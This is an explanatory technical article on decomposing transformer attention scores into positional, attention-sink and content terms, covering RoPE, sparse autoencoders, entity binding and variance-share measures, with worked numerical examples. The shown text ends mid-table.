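# Position, attention sinks and content in decomposed attention scores

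## What is an attention score, and why try to take it apart?

Large language models such as GPT-2, Llama and Claude are transformers, neural networks that predict what comes next in a text. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer of the network takes the vector as input, computes something and adds the result to the vector, so at any depth a token's vector is the sum of its starting value and whatever the earlier layers added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and much of the field's other vocabulary comes from the same paper.

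Attention carries information from one token to another, while the rest of a layer works on one token at a time. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. A head uses one computation to determine which tokens it copies from and another to determine what it copies. Attention scores are part of the first computation.

### From two vectors to a score

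A language model might be given the prompt "The hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z. Which box is the jam in?" *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) tests two open models on longer versions of this prompt, with nine objects and nine boxes. A model could answer correctly by having an attention head at the last token attend to the earlier token "Z" and copy that letter forward.

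The head starts by computing a query from the residual stream $x_t$ of the last token, $q = W_Q x_t$. It also computes a key for every token it could attend to, $k_s = W_K x_s$. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ come out of training and stay the same for every text. The attention score of a token is the dot product of the query with that token's key (multiply matching entries, add up the results), divided by the square root of the number of entries:

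$$\text{score} = \frac{q \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Some papers call this number a logit. The division stops scores from growing merely because the vectors are long.

Queries and keys in real heads often have 64 or 128 entries. In this made-up head, they have four. The query is (2, 2, 1, 0), and we score only three tokens in the text.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Score | Attention weight |
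|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token of the text | (0, 0, 10, 0) | 10 | 5 | 70.5% |
| O | (2, 0, 0, 3) | 4 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Z | (2, 2, 0, 1) | 8 | 4 | 25.9% |

The last column comes from the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then copies from each token in proportion to its weight.

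Now add 10 to all three scores. Every exponential grows by the same factor, $e^{10}$, and so does the total, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_j}}{e^c \sum_k e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Adding the same constant to all of one query's scores has no effect on what the head does, because the attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Z gets about 7.4 times the weight of O because its score is 2 higher, and it would get the same multiple if the scores were 104 and 102. A score therefore has no natural zero. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) rely on this in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* when they subtract the smallest value from a set of score contributions before comparing sets. The constant can differ from one query to the next, which makes raw scores hard to compare across queries,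 and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise them.

Differences among very low scores hardly matter either. Two more tokens with scores of −6 and −12 would differ by more than O and Z do, but both would get almost no weight. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning*, call this attention-irrelevant variance and think there is a lot of it. If they are right, a method could account for most of the variation in a head's scores and still miss what determines its attention.

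Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives $x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the QK matrix, turns two residual-stream vectors directly into a score. The expression is bilinear, meaning that if either vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the parts' contributions.

### How position gets in

A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Apart from that rule, nothing described so far depends on word order. The meaning of a sentence does, so models add information about order in one of two main ways.

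GPT-2 learns a vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector before the first layer, giving $x_i = e_i + p_i$, where $e_i$ depends on the token and $p_i$ on its position. The residual stream therefore carries both kinds of information. A first-layer attention score multiplies two such sums, which gives four products, and only one of them doesn't involve position.

The other way is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*. It rotates the queries and keys inside the head and adds nothing to the residual stream. Suppose each query and key has just two entries, so that we can draw it as an arrow on a sheet of paper. RoPE turns the query at position $m$ by an angle $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ by $n\theta$. A dot product depends on the lengths of the arrows and the angle between them. RoPE leaves the lengths unchanged and shifts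 the angle by $(m-n)\theta$, so position affects the score only through the offset $m-n$, the number of positions separating the two tokens. With $\theta$ at 30 degrees and two arrows of length 1 that started out parallel, the dot product is 1 at offset 0, about 0.87 at offset 1, zero at offset 3 and −1 at offset 6, whether the tokens are at positions 3 and 9 or at 1,003 and 1,009.

A real head splits its entries into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. With 128 entries and the speeds that Su and colleagues chose, the fastest pair completes a circle about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. They showed that, with these speeds, an upper bound on the score tends to fall as the distance between tokens grows. They thought this suited language, because distant words are usually less related. A trained head's scores can still vary below that bound, so they need not fall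 with distance. *TriAttention* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory that long texts require, calls RoPE the dominant scheme in modern models and describes some heads that favour nearby tokens and others that favour distant ones.

Many models also place a BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token before the text. This token is always the same, and because tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the text that follows can't change its vector at any layer. Each head therefore gives it the same key for every text.

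### What a list of features leaves out

A residual-stream vector is unreadable as it stands. The usual working assumption, which Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, set out before questioning how far it goes, is that the vector is a weighted sum of features:

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction that stands for some property of the input (this token is a food, this passage is in French), and $a_i$ is how strongly that property is present. For any one token, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. There can be more features than the vector has dimensions, because the directions only need to be roughly perpendicular. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. They usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained on many activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. People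 then label the entries, mostly by reading the passages where each is most active.

The result is a list of features whose sum doesn't depend on their order. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a duck perched on a capybara. The sum of a duck vector and a capybara vector describes a capybara perched on a duck equally well. The box prompt has the same problem. Its active features would include hat, jam, box, O and Z. If the letters were swapped, so that the hat was in box Z and the jam in box O, the list would stay the same but the right answer would change.

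Binding is the model's record of which entity goes with which role or attribute. In an example from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), a model that reads "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie" needs to bind Ann to pie before it can say who loves pie. How well neural networks can represent such relations has been debated since 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the networks were inherently limited in expressing relations that have a direction.

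A feature list for a single token might still show the binding, because a model keeps a separate vector for each token and by the middle layers the vector at "Z" may contain some trace of "jam". Earlier studies, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise them, find that the last entity in a group collects information about the others. But the trace has to differ somehow from the vector of a token that is itself the word "jam". In the simplest scheme that Wattenberg and Viégas consider, a layer passes the earlier token's vector through a matrix $A$ before adding it: $t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$. An SAE would then find two directions for jam that look unrelated, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A researcher who doesn't know $A$ can't easily tell that the two are related, and the dictionary fills up with near-duplicates.

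A second scheme is harder to capture with a list of features. The model could attach one arbitrary tag to both "jam" and "Z", and a different tag to "hat" and "O". A tag has no meaning by itself and could be effectively random from one text to the next, which would leave an SAE with nothing regular to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas say that their arguments are conjectural and often concern idealised networks, so these arguments don't prove that feature lists must fail. But they are a reason to look at two tokens at once, because the only informative fact about tags is whether two of them match.

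### Pairs of features

Comparing two tokens is exactly what a QK matrix does. Write the residual stream on the query side as a sum of features $f_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and on the key side as a sum of features $g_j$ with strengths $b_j$. Because the score is bilinear, it becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \left(f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_j\right)$$

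Each term belongs to one query-key feature pair. It is the product of the two features' strengths and a number that the head's weights fix for that pair.

The made-up head shows how this might recover a binding. Let the first entry of its vectors stand for the pair "a box label is needed" and "this is a box label", which contributes 2 to the score of O and 2 to the score of Z. Let the second entry stand for "the question is about jam" and "this shares a clause with jam", which contributes 2 to Z and nothing to O. The relation that the list left out is now a term in a sum. (Features in real models don't line up with single entries like this, hence the SAEs.)

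*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applies this expansion to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. It adds terms for a constant bias and for whatever the SAE fails to reproduce, so that the terms sum to the full score, and lists them in order of size. The researchers developed this approach because their earlier method took attention weights as given. When the model finished "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", that method could trace the name to the earlier token "Sally" but could not explain why the model had attended there. The paper lists entity binding among the topics they would like to study next.

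Wynroe and Sharkey point out that features found separately on each side don't show which keys matter to which queries. That requires looking at pairs of features, and there are far too many pairs to read. Wynroe and Sharkey used small dictionaries of 2,400 features per side on one layer of GPT-2, and with twelve heads that already makes about 69 million combinations. The count grows with the square of the dictionary size, so everyone who works this way has to rank or prune. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, for example, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) first kept only the 100 highest-scoring key features.

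RoPE also complicates the formula. Its rotation sits between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$, so the number attached to a pair now varies with the offset. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that scores in models with RoPE depend on positional information that the residual stream doesn't contain, but they expect their approach to extend to these models.

### The worry

If researchers rank pairs by size, their conclusions depend heavily on what the largest terms represent. In the made-up head, the largest contribution to any score is the 5 that goes to the first token, and that 5 has nothing to do with hats, jam or boxes.

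Real heads often look like that. An attention sink is a token that draws a large attention weight regardless of the text, and it is usually the first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the sink in the smallest GPT-2 on 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position 56.3% of their attention on average. An even spread would have given it between 2.5% and 5%. To put that much weight on one token out of 30, with the other 29 tied, a head has to score that token about 3.6 above the rest, whereas Z scored 2 above O.

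An attention score also depends on the distance between the two tokens. According to *TriAttention*, the queries of most heads cluster around a fixed centre before the rotation, whatever the text, and so do the keys. To the extent that they do, distance alone determines the score. Elhage and colleagues left position out of their main treatment because it would have complicated the equations, but they found a few "primarily positional" heads in their small models, including one that attended to either the current token or the previous one.

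Learned features could easily absorb all this. Wynroe and Sharkey could not make sense of one of their densest query features, which was active on a large share of tokens, until they checked the key features it paired with. One of the strongest of these was active only on BOS tokens. A commenter on their post raised the broader concern that SAEs would learn features that mix position with meaning, and proposed computing, for each feature, the share of variation in its activity that position explains. Values near 0% or 100% would mean that the two had separated cleanly.

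Subtracting position and sinks as noise could remove something the model uses. Wynroe and Sharkey suspect that attending to BOS turns a head off when it has nothing useful to copy, and a model may need that often. Position can also be part of the answer. In the box prompt, the jam is the second object and Z is the second box. A head could reach Z by matching jam with jam, or by matching second with second, using what Lee and colleagues call an order-ID, a code for an item's place in the list. Both routes lead to the same letter and could produce the same score.

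## How can a score be split into position, sink and content terms?

A score is bilinear, so we can expand it using any parts that add up to the query and any parts that add up to the key, whether or not those parts are features. The simplest choice that separates position from content splits each vector into its average over many tokens and the remainder.

### Four terms

Run a model over a large collection of text and record one head's query and key at every token, before RoPE rotates them. Let $\bar q$ be the average query and $\bar k$ the average key. Then the query at position $t$ and the key at position $s$ are

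$$q_t = \bar q + \tilde q_t, \qquad k_s = \bar k + \tilde k_s$$

where the deviations $\tilde q_t$ and $\tilde k_s$ average to zero over the collection. RoPE affects the score only through the offset $\Delta = t - s$, so write $R_\Delta$ for the net rotation at that offset. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\cdot\text{score} = \underbrace{\bar q^\top R_\Delta \bar k}_{\text{positional kernel}} + \underbrace{\bar q^\top R_\Delta \tilde k_s}_{\text{key-only term}} + \underbrace{\tilde q_t^\top R_\Delta \bar k}_{\text{query's distance preference}} + \underbrace{\tilde q_t^\top R_\Delta \tilde k_s}_{\text{content term}}$$

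There is no approximation here. The four terms always sum to the score, whatever the head does.

The positional kernel depends only on the offset. If every query and key equaled its average, the kernel would be the whole score.

The key-only term is the extra score that a token gets from the average query because of its own key. Attention sinks mostly appear in this term. The BOS token has the same key in every text, so its deviation from the average key is constant, and if the average query points along that deviation, BOS gets a high score from nearly every query. The name "key-only" is slightly loose because, with RoPE, the term still changes with the offset, though not by much if the relevant entries belong to slowly rotating pairs. Part of a sink's score can also depend on the query. That part involves the deviations of both the query and the BOS key, so it counts as content, even though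 BOS carries no information about the text.

*Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) made the key-only term an explicit component of image-recognition transformers, whose tokens are image patches. The model computes a number from each token alone and adds it to that token's score for every query. The training objective set no target for this number, but it came to approximate the token's average score across all queries, more closely in deeper layers. In a model without RoPE, that average is the key-only term plus a constant.

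The third term is a preference for certain distances that varies with the query. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a small model on a task that requires such a preference. A marker at the querying token determined whether the model should copy the token one or three steps back. One head learned to do both perfectly at the sequence lengths used in training. The average key was the same for both markers, but the average query differed between them, and so did the distances the head favoured.

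The content term should contain the box prompt's useful match, which pairs the query feature "the question is about jam" with the key feature "this shares a clause with jam". Both features are absent from most tokens, so they are almost entirely deviation from the averages. If a feature is instead active on nearly every token at about the same strength, most of it is included in the averages, and its interactions go mainly to the other terms.

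### Models built with separate terms

Engineers designed scores as sums of this kind years before anyone split the scores of a trained head. In 2018 Shaw and colleagues gave each distance, up to some maximum, its own learned vector and added it to the key. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) expands the resulting score into a content match and a term that raises or lowers the score at each distance, depending on the current query.

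Transformer-XL, a 2019 model for long texts, had all four terms, which *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) calls content-based addressing, a content-dependent position bias, a global content bias and a global position bias. The two global terms replace the query with learned vectors, which *The Devil is in the Detail* (2021) writes as $u$ and $v$. The vector $u$ multiplies the key's content, so it corresponds to the average query in the key-only term, and $v$ corresponds to the average query in the kernel. Transformer-XL could set the two vectors independently, but a model with RoPE has a single average query for both terms, so a change to a head's sink may also change its distance preferences.

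Later models kept different terms. *DeBERTa* (2020) kept the content-content term and the two cross terms between content and position, but left out the position-position term. TUPE, the model in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (2020), added content-content and position-position terms, computed with separate weight matrices, and had no cross terms. It did much better than earlier methods on a standard set of language tests. TUPE also treated position differently for the marker at the start of the text, whose vector has to summarise the whole passage. According to *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* (2021), this was in case ordinary position terms biased the marker toward the first few words.

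### What cancels in the softmax

Without RoPE, $R_\Delta$ disappears from the formula. The first term becomes $\bar q \cdot \bar k$, which is the same for every pair of tokens. The third becomes $\tilde q_t \cdot \bar k$, which depends on the query but not on the key. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change the softmax, so both terms cancel and only the key-only and content terms remain. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves that two sets of scores give the same attention weights only if they differ by a constant, so nothing else can be removed.

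Adding the same vector to every key doesn't change the attention weights, a fact that has appeared several times in work on efficiency. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) showed that the constant vector many models add to every key is redundant. *SageAttention* (2024) subtracts the average key from all keys before rounding them to 8-bit numbers, and only the rounding changes the attention weights.

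Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SageAttention2*, used the full four-term expansion to round queries and keys to 4 bits, which leaves only the whole numbers from −7 to 7. Any entry less than a fourteenth the size of the largest one becomes zero. This is a serious problem because the queries in a head closely resemble one another, as do the keys, and the part they share can use up the whole range. When Zhang and colleagues rounded Llama 3's queries and keys in the simplest way, the model scored 25% on a multiple-choice test, no better than guessing. They solved this by subtracting the averages, rounding only the deviations, computing the key-only term separately and dropping the two terms that cancel.

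Those terms cancel in Llama, even though it uses RoPE, because Zhang and colleagues average the queries and keys after the rotation. Any single vector subtracted from all of a text's rotated keys cancels. An average taken before the rotation does not cancel, because RoPE rotates it by a different angle for each key, so it is no longer the same vector for every key when the head takes dot products. The positional kernel exists only because of this difference in rotation. "The mean key" is therefore ambiguous in a model with RoPE, and the two meanings give different splits.

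GPT-2 needs a third kind of average, taken separately at each position. It has no rotation, so a single average key would cancel entirely, and everything that its learned position vectors contribute would stay in the deviations, mixed with content. Let $\bar k_s$ be the average key at position $s$ over many texts, and $\bar q_t$ the average query at position $t$. The kernel is now $\bar q_t \cdot \bar k_s$, which may depend on the two positions themselves and not only on their offset. The third term, $\tilde q_t \cdot \bar k_s$, no longer cancels because it varies with $s$.

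Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, did this one step earlier, in the residual stream. They wrote the vector at position $t$ of passage $c$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\text{pos}_t$ is how far the average at position $t$ lies from it, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the same for passage $c$, and the residual is the remainder. This is a two-way analysis of variance. Song and Zhong then merged the passage and residual terms into one content term and expanded the QK product into a position-position term, a content-content term and two cross terms. They applied this to induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and repeat what came after it. In the examples they plotted, the content-content term determined attention both to identical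 tokens and to the tokens that followed them, so these heads were matching tokens rather than simply attending a fixed distance back.

If every text starts with BOS and keys are averaged separately at each position, the average key at the first position is the BOS key, so the BOS key's deviation from the average is zero. This moves the whole sink from the key-only term into the kernel, even though the head hasn't changed. A researcher who finds that position explains more of GPT-2's scores than of Llama's should check whether this is the reason.

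Even in GPT-2's first layer, where each vector starts as a token part plus a position part, the keys don't separate exactly. The model rescales every vector to a standard length before the head reads it, and the scaling factor depends on the token and the position together. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, replaced the true keys with approximate ones that do separate. For the six heads in the study, this typically moved about 5% of the attention to different positions. Gibson also applied the softmax to the positional part alone, which turns the sum into a product:

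$$\text{attention weight of token } i \;\propto\; \text{pos}_i \times \text{content}_i$$

The factors $\text{pos}_i$ are the weights the head would give if all tokens were identical. They depended only weakly on the querying token, which suggests the third term was small in that layer.

### The kernel as a sum of cosines

With RoPE, the kernel has a simple formula. Say that in the $i$-th of the pairs that RoPE rotates, the average query is an arrow of length $|\bar q_i|$ at angle $\alpha_i$, and the average key has length $|\bar k_i|$ and angle $\beta_i$. At positions $t$ and $s$, the rotation moves those angles to $\alpha_i + t\theta_i$ and $\beta_i + s\theta_i$. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, and that angle is now $\Delta\theta_i + \alpha_i - \beta_i$. Adding up the pairs gives

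$$\text{kernel}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_i |\bar q_i|\,|\bar k_i| \cos(\Delta\theta_i + \phi_i), \qquad \phi_i = \alpha_i - \beta_i$$

The speeds $\theta_i$ are fixed by design, so training can change only how strongly each pair contributes and where in its cycle it starts. *TriAttention* uses this series to predict, from the averages alone, which distances a head will attend to most.

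Suppose that a head has just two active pairs, with speeds of 60 and 10 degrees per token, and that both peak at the previous token:

$$\text{kernel}(\Delta) = 2\cos(60°(\Delta-1)) + 2\cos(10°(\Delta-1))$$

| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 2.97 | 4 | 2.97 | −0.27 | 3 |

The previous token gets the highest score, as intended, but the token seven steps back gets the second highest, because by then the fast pair has completed a full rotation. A real head has dozens of pairs rotating at different speeds, so these false peaks tend to average out.

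How could a head get all its pairs to peak at one chosen offset? Singh and colleagues answer this with what they call a shared carrier. Assume that every key is a fixed vector $\rho u$ plus content that averages to zero, where $u$ has length 1 and $\rho$ sets the size. Assume also that every query is the same fixed vector turned back by $K$ steps, plus content that averages to zero. Once RoPE has rotated it, the fixed part of the query at position $t$ points exactly where the fixed part of the key at position $t-K$ points. Their lemma states that the score at offset $\Delta$, averaged over content and before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, is

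$$\rho^2 \sum_i p_i \cos\big((\Delta - K)\theta_i\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of $u$'s squared length that lies in pair $i$. At $\Delta = K$ every cosine equals 1, and the sum can't be larger than that. The maximum is unique unless some other offset in range brings every active pair back to its starting point at the same time. Singh and colleagues also proved a converse. The kernel of any RoPE head is a series of cosines, and it reaches the largest value that its amplitudes allow at offset $K$ only if all the active pairs line up there.

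The carrier $u$ is common to all keys and contains no information about the text. The rotation turns it into a measure of distance.

To see whether training finds this solution, Singh and colleagues taught one-head models to copy the token $K$ steps back in short sequences of random tokens. For $K$ of 2 and 3, the average vector accounted for 80% to 86% of the mean squared length of the keys and queries, compared with about 1.6% if they had no shared direction. The kernel computed from these averages peaked at the right offset. The cosine similarity between the average query and the average key was only 0.07 for $K=2$ and −0.40 for $K=3$, but turning the key back by $K$ steps raised it to 0.83 and 0.87.

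For $K=1$, by contrast, the kernel peaked at offset 0, the querying token itself, but the content term made the model correctly attend to the previous token. At offset 0 the query and key come from the same token, so their deviations are related and their product doesn't average to zero. In these models it was negative enough to push attention off the current token. The head therefore did part of a purely positional task through the term we have been calling content.

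This toy model used random tokens, so the content term's average could differ only at offset 0. In ordinary text, neighbouring tokens resemble each other more than distant ones do, so the average may change with distance at many offsets.

### Why there is no single correct split

The kernel can reasonably be defined as either the product of the averages or the average score at each offset. These definitions agree only when the content term averages to zero at every offset.

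Han and Ji (2025), in *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization*, skipped the vectors and fitted the scores of a Llama model directly. They approximated the score of token $j$ by query $i$ as a sum of three numbers, one for the distance, one for the query and one for the key:

$$W_{i,j} \approx a_{i-j} + b_i + c_j$$

We could add 5 to every $a$, subtract 5 from every $c$, and get the same fit. That is harmless, but there is a worse ambiguity. Add $\lambda(i-j)$ to the distance part, subtract $\lambda i$ from the query part and add $\lambda j$ to the key part, and the changes cancel exactly. A head that prefers nearby tokens, by a steady amount per step, therefore looks the same as a head that prefers tokens late in the text. For any one query they are the same thing. (Han and Ji's solver adds a tiny penalty on large values, which picks out one of the many equivalent answers.)

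Han and Ji used RoPE to get around this in a second experiment. They took a real query and a real key and changed only the rotation to compute the score the pair would have had at another distance, so distance varied while the tokens stayed fixed. For a fixed query, the sum of a distance part and a key part correlated with the scores at 0.947. However, both parts are specific to that query. The distance part combines the kernel with the query's own distance preference, and the key part combines the key-only and content terms. A good fit therefore shows that distance and key contribute nearly independently, but it doesn't measure how much of the score comes from position.

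The averages also depend on the texts used to compute them. If a different corpus shifts the average key by some vector, every key's deviation from that average shifts by the opposite vector, so the four terms change but their sum stays the same. This may be a minor problem for broad collections of text. *TriAttention* needs average queries to decide which keys to keep in memory. The model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 46.2% when the averages came from the HTML of Google's home page and 46.7% when they came from chat conversations.

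Narrow collections are much riskier, and tests of binding usually use them. If every prompt follows the box template word for word, the same position always holds a box letter. The average key at that position then includes whatever the model uses to represent "this is a box label", and subtracting the average removes it. Whether the order-ID counts as position or content also depends on which prompts are averaged. In the template, the second box is always at the same position, so the subtraction would remove its order-ID too. In varied text, the second item of a list can be anywhere, so the same order-ID would survive the subtraction and count as content.

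In later layers, a head's input vectors also contain positional information. Song and Zhong found a clear positional component in every layer of GPT-2. Its size relative to the centred vectors, by their measure and averaged over layers, was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2, both on web text. Llama 2 uses RoPE, which adds nothing to the residual stream, so its layers must have computed the positional information. If a split uses one average key for all positions, this information stays in the deviations from that average, so a small kernel is weak evidence that a head's scores don't depend on position.

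Song and Zhong also found that the positional and contextual directions were close to perpendicular in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05, and somewhat less so in Llama 2, with 0.19. This makes the two easier to separate in the residual stream, but the score can still contain terms that combine them, because a QK matrix can multiply any direction on the query side with any direction on the key side.

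### What share of a score is content?

After choosing a split, we can measure how much each term explains, usually as a share of variance. There are several ways to define this share.

Before computing the position, sink and content terms, we should subtract each query's average from its scores. Otherwise a method can get credit for explaining variation that doesn't affect the attention weights. Han and Ji's three-part fit had a correlation of 0.865 with the scores, but one of its parts was a constant for each query, which, as they point out, doesn't change the softmax output.

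If the score is a sum of terms, $T = x_1 + x_2 + \dots$, its variance is the sum of the terms' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. Dividing each term's variance by the total ignores the covariances, so the shares may not add up to 100%. Some papers report standard deviations instead. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) drops the terms that cancel and then reports that the interaction between token vectors accounts for 76%, 77%, 91% and 76% of the standard deviation in the four heads of a small image model. Squaring these gives variance ratios of about 58%, 59%, 83% and 58%.

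A third definition uses each term's covariance with the total:

$$\text{share of } x_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, T)}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

These shares always sum to 100% because each covariance between two terms is split equally between them. A share can be negative if its term tends to offset the others.

A component's share of a vector can differ from its share of the scores. Singh and colleagues report that the average makes up 80% of the squared length of the keys, but this doesn't mean that the kernel explains 80% of the scores. In a model without RoPE, the average could make up 99% of every key and have no influence on attention.

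Here is a made-up case with one query and five tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, each token's score comes from a single term, and the query's own distance preference is zero.

| Token | Key-only term | Kernel | Content term | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 84% |
| Previous token | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 11% |
| Correct box | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| Wrong box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
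| Wrong box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |

The scores have a mean of 2.6 and a variance of 5.44. The covariances with the total are 4.08 for the key-only term, 1.12 for the kernel and 0.24 for content, which gives shares of 75%, 21% and 4%. (Dividing each term's own variance by the total would give 106%, 47% and 26%. The terms are negatively correlated here, because each one is high on a token where the others are zero.)

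The share of variance that a term explains depends on which tokens we compare. The content term explains little of the variance across the whole table, but all of it among the three boxes, whose scores are 3, 0 and 0. If the softmax ran over just these three, the correct box would get 91% of the attention, so the head clearly distinguishes it from the wrong ones.

Less drastic changes than dropping everything except the boxes also shift the shares. Leaving out only BOS makes the kernel's share 71% and content's 29%. Keeping all five tokens and adding 95 more that score zero, as a longer prompt might, makes the shares 59% for the key-only term, 26% for the kernel and 15% for content. Content's share is then more than three times what it was with the five tokens alone, although attention on the correct box falls slightly, from 4.2% to 3.5%.

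The three boxes are the right comparison for finding which box the head has matched to the jam, since the sink and the previous token aren't candidate answers. Measuring how much the head copies from any box requires including BOS in the comparison. In the original five-token case, the three boxes together get less than 5% of the attention.

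## How much of a score can be predicted from position alone?

No published study seems to answer this question directly for a language model. A direct answer would report how much of the variance in all the scores a head computes on ordinary text comes from the positional kernel, the sink, the pull toward the previous token and the content term. Researchers have published related measurements, which are easy to mistake for shares of score variance.

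Kenealy and Mozer report an R² of 0.269 for the relation between attention weights, which come after the softmax, and the absolute position of the querying token. This doesn't mean that position explains 27% of a score. The querying token's position is the same for all of a query's scores, so anything that depends on it alone cancels in the softmax. It can still be related to the weights, because a query late in a text has more tokens to divide its attention among. The kernel, by contrast, concerns differences between the scores of a single query.

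### Predicting scores from average queries and keys

The broadest measurement comes from *TriAttention*. Choosing which keys to keep in memory requires a guess about what later queries will look like, so the paper first measures how much queries vary:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[q] \rVert}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert q \rVert]}$$

This is the length of the average query divided by the average length of a query, before RoPE rotates anything. The same formula works for keys. If all the vectors point the same way, $R$ is 1, and if they scatter evenly in all directions, it is 0. The open model Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, and $R$ came out between 0.977 and 0.980 on mathematics, code and chat. About 90% of heads exceeded 0.95, according to the main text. (A table in the appendix has 84.7% for the same model.)

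These values are high, but they allow content to affect the queries more than one might expect. If every query has length 1 and $R$ is 0.95, their mean has length 0.95 and the typical deviation from it has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 0.31$, about a third as much.

$R$ also doesn't show whether the kernel varies with distance. The slowest of RoPE's rotating pairs turns by less than 7 degrees over 1,000 tokens. If a head's average query and key lie entirely in that pair and its kernel starts at its peak, the kernel falls by less than 1% over that distance. Such a head could have an $R$ of 0.99 even if something other than position causes nearly all the differences between its scores.

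The paper's second test compares predicted scores with real ones. The prediction is the kernel, computed from average queries and keys measured on separate calibration texts. For each query in a sequence of about 10,000 tokens, the test correlates the real scores at offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on with the predictions at the same offsets. It then averages these correlations over all queries to get one number per head, $\bar r$. For the first head of the first layer, which the paper uses as its example to avoid cherry-picking, $\bar r$ was 0.72. The mean over all heads exceeded 0.5 in each of three models, from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

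The spread around that mean is wide. The paper gives threshold counts for Qwen3-8B and for GLM-4.7-Flash, which has 940 heads and a different attention design that stores compressed keys.

| Share of heads with | Qwen3-8B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ above 0.95 | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| $\bar r$ above 0.5 | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| $\bar r$ above 0.7 | 13.0% | 23.1% |
| $\bar r$ above 0.9 | 0.8% | 1.7% |

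Most heads in both models have tightly clustered vectors, yet nearly half of them have a correlation below 0.5. Only about nine heads in Qwen3-8B exceed 0.9. Although GLM's vectors are more concentrated than Qwen's, it has slightly fewer heads above 0.5. It does have more above 0.7.

### Why a correlation of 0.5 doesn't mean half the variance

We first square the correlation to get the share of variance that a prediction explains after we rescale it to fit best, so 0.5 corresponds to 25% and 0.7 to 49%. The conversion is rough here because $\bar r$ is an average over queries, and the square of an average generally differs from the average of the squares.

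Whether the measure allows rescaling also matters. If a query's real scores rose and fell exactly as the kernel predicts, but twice as far, their correlation with the kernel would be 1, while the kernel's covariance with the scores would be only half of the scores' variance.

The choice of offsets makes a much bigger difference. In a made-up example, one head's query has 10,000 tokens before it. The kernel adds 3 to the scores of the nearest 16 tokens and nothing to the rest. Content adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to every score.

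| Offsets compared | Variance from kernel | Variance from content | Kernel's share | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, … 8,192 (14 offsets) | 2.07 | 1 | 67% | 0.82 |
| all 10,000 | 0.014 | 1 | 1.4% | 0.12 |

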